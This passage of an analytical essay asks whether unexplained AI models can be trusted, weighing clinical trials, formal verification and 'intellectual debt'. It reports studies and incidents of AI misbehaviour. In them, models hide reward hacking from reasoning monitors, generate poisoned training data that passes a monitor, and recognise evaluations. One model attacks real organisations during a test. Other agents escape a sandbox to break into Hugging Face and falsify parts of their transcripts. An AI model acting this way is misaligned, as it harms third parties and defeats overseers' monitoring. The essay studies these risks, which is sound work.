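Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team's main goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but that it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. This work includes detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention and finding its causes. The change is partly due to urgency, because Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read.

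Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that nobody knows anything about what happens inside these models. Researchers can sometimes detect a suspicion, trace a cause or correct a mistake. But nobody can inspect one of the newest models and certify that it has no dangerous habits, and Amodei's target is for 2027.

### Surprises in training and testing

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with another model's help, to catch misbehaviour. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the run as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

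Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures on reward hacking from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Words associated with it became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

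Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26 percent more, or 1,260, at the end. It would have left 112 unmentioned at the start and about 459 at the end. Someone who counted only the telltale words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

Google compared this with a similar run without the penalty, in which the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. But this was one small run, not part of any model that Google released, and it doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything, since training may simply have made certain words less likely. Researchers at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in March 2025. They had learned from experiments, without a full explanation, what such a penalty tends to do. The accident surprised Google mainly because nobody had meant to apply the penalty.

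Developers also screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

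So data can pass a screen and still teach a model to misbehave. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens by chance, because Claude was searching for such data and could see how the monitor responded. The game was deliberately one-sided, screening is only one of several defences, and a large model might respond differently. The researchers want to use the examples they found to improve monitors.

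One problem with testing is that a model may recognise a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026), reports on models that the UK AI Security Institute examined before their release. It found that many of the properties that let people monitor a model are weakening, some faster than expected. In one of the tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

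A model can consider that it is being tested without changing its behavior, so this figure alone does not show that the test results were wrong. If the model considers this just as often in ordinary use, it may be unable to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The results are misleading if it can distinguish them and behaves differently in tests.

Anthropic tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behavior. Its investigators used interpretability tools on transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge connected internal signs of suspicion with a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated whether the suspicion made the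 model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader doesn't know how to correct the other test results.

### Anaesthetics and clinical trials

People rely on many things they can't explain. In October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, used ether to keep a patient unconscious during an operation, and surgeons in other countries were using it within months. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the more potent it is. Doctors could use this rule to estimate the strength of new anaesthetics, but it did not explain how the drugs worked. Later evidence suggested that they act on nerve cell proteins, but researchers still can't fully explain how they make people unconscious.

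In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that we should not demand explanations from medical AI if it is accurate. He pointed to medicine, where regulators approve drugs on evidence that they are safe and effective and do not require companies to show how they work.

London also noted that plausible explanations can mislead doctors. In the 1980s many of them gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial of two of these drugs later proved a better guide than this reasoning. Of the roughly 750 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of a similar number who took a placebo.

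This is a strong reply to the view that only an explanation can justify trust. But clinical trials depend on certain conditions, and AI systems meet some of those conditions better than others.

A drug keeps the same chemical structure for as long as its maker sells it, and human bodies change very slowly. A trained network with fixed weights is even more stable, since developers can run exact copies. But developers replace or retrain their models every few months, and Betley's experiment showed that a little extra training on one task can change a model's behaviour on other tasks. Users also give the same model different instructions and tools.

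**Repeatable trials.** Researchers can test an AI system far more often than a drug. A simple formula gives an idea of what the tests are worth. If a failure happens with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about

3 / n

If 10,000 test conversations contain no serious failure, we can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to 3,000 failures in ten million real conversations.

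The same limit applies to drugs. Halothane, an anaesthetic that came into use in 1956, caused severe liver damage in perhaps one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients would have had about a 74 percent chance of including no such case. Doctors found the problem only after many people had received halothane, which is why regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug.

The formula also works only if the trials resemble real use. Drug trials also fall short here, since they often leave out very old or very ill patients. The gap between trials and real use is wider for a general-purpose AI model, because people keep finding new uses for it.

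Harm in a drug trial is usually limited to the people who took the drug, and doctors can stop the trial. These limits sometimes fail, as when thalidomide injured thousands of unborn children around 1960. An AI agent with internet access can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

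Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. So suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better, and can lead it to treat real people as if they did not exist.

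**Subjects that do not recognise the trial.** Patients may feel better because they know they are in a trial, so researchers give some of them a placebo and don't tell any of them which treatment they are getting. But a patient's liver reacts to halothane the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently when tested, because the company had installed software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution until they were over. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving.

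Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. This could change the arithmetic considerably. Suppose a model classifies 96 percent of 10,000 trials as possible tests and, in the worst case, we can learn nothing from its behaviour in those trials. That leaves 400 useful trials, and 3/400 is 0.75 percent, so ten million real conversations could contain 75,000 failures.

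The comparison with medicine works best for tools such as a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. Its developers can freeze one version, test it on past patients whose diagnoses are known, and have a doctor check what it finds. The comparison works much less well for an agent that acts on its own on the internet, which may meet situations nobody tested and may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

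### Checking the work instead of the worker

Another reply is that people can check a machine's answer without knowing how the machine reached it. If a machine reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can do the multiplication, even without knowing whether the machine is honest.

Proof checkers extend this idea to much longer arguments. A person writes a specification, an exact statement of what must be true. A machine writes a proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People have to trust the specification and the checker, but not whatever wrote the proof, so a mathematician can accept a checked proof from a model that nobody can explain.

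The same method works for some software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before the proof would work. Experts had previously done this kind of work by hand, and it was very slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

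Here people have better grounds to trust an unexplained system's result than to trust most human-written software. A proof also covers cases that nobody tested, which according to premise 1 requires understanding the machine. The premise leaves out a third option, which is to check separately that the output has the right properties.

But the check covers only what the specification states. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list passes. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Anthropic's proofs have limits of this kind too. One proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size and only when the program does one thing at a time.

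For many tasks, nobody can write the specification. No formal statement captures what makes a translation faithful or medical advice sensible, and nobody knows how to state "will not harm anyone" as a property of a trillion weights. The office with the foreign contract could show the translation to someone who reads the original language, but the office would then depend on that person. If nobody can read the original, a second translation program might catch some errors, but it could share the first program's mistakes.

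AI developers face the same problem when they supervise agents. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. This can work. In July 2026, AI agents doing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry notes that OpenAI concluded its usual monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running.

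Such a monitor only works if the model writes out its reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does this less often than earlier models did, and that OpenAI says it did not intend the change. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects the thoughts of AI models to become harder to monitor. Checking what a system produces therefore justifies trust most firmly in mathematics and some software, where people can specify exactly what they want. In other areas, the checker is often a person who lacks time or another model that nobody can explain.

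### Intellectual debt

In a 2019 *New Yorker* essay, *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for the result of finding answers first and explanations later. Such a debt can be worth taking on. People took aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain, and they were better off than if they had waited for an explanation.

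Doctors used chloroform without knowing how it killed some patients. In 1848 fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener died within minutes of receiving it to have a toenail removed. Similar deaths followed, and doctors argued for decades about whether the drug stopped the heart or the breathing. In 1911 Alfred Goodman Levy showed in experiments on cats that light doses could throw the heart into a fatal rhythm. Before that, a cautious doctor might have given too little, thinking it safer.

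Zittrain was more worried about what happens when many unexplained systems interact. One of his examples was an out-of-print book about flies that Amazon listed at more than a million dollars in 2011. Two sellers were using automatic pricing. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first. After each had responded once, the prices had gone up by a factor of

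0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price of $100 passes $1.7 million after about 41 rounds. Each rule was simple, and each seller presumably understood their own. With learned systems, people may not know even their own system's rules, so they would be less likely to foresee the result.

Zittrain recommended keeping track of these debts so that somebody can repay them. AI developers have one advantage over Levy, because they can save a network and examine every number in it later, provided they keep it available. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Henry reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR judged that the agents had successfully falsified small passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not question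 the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.
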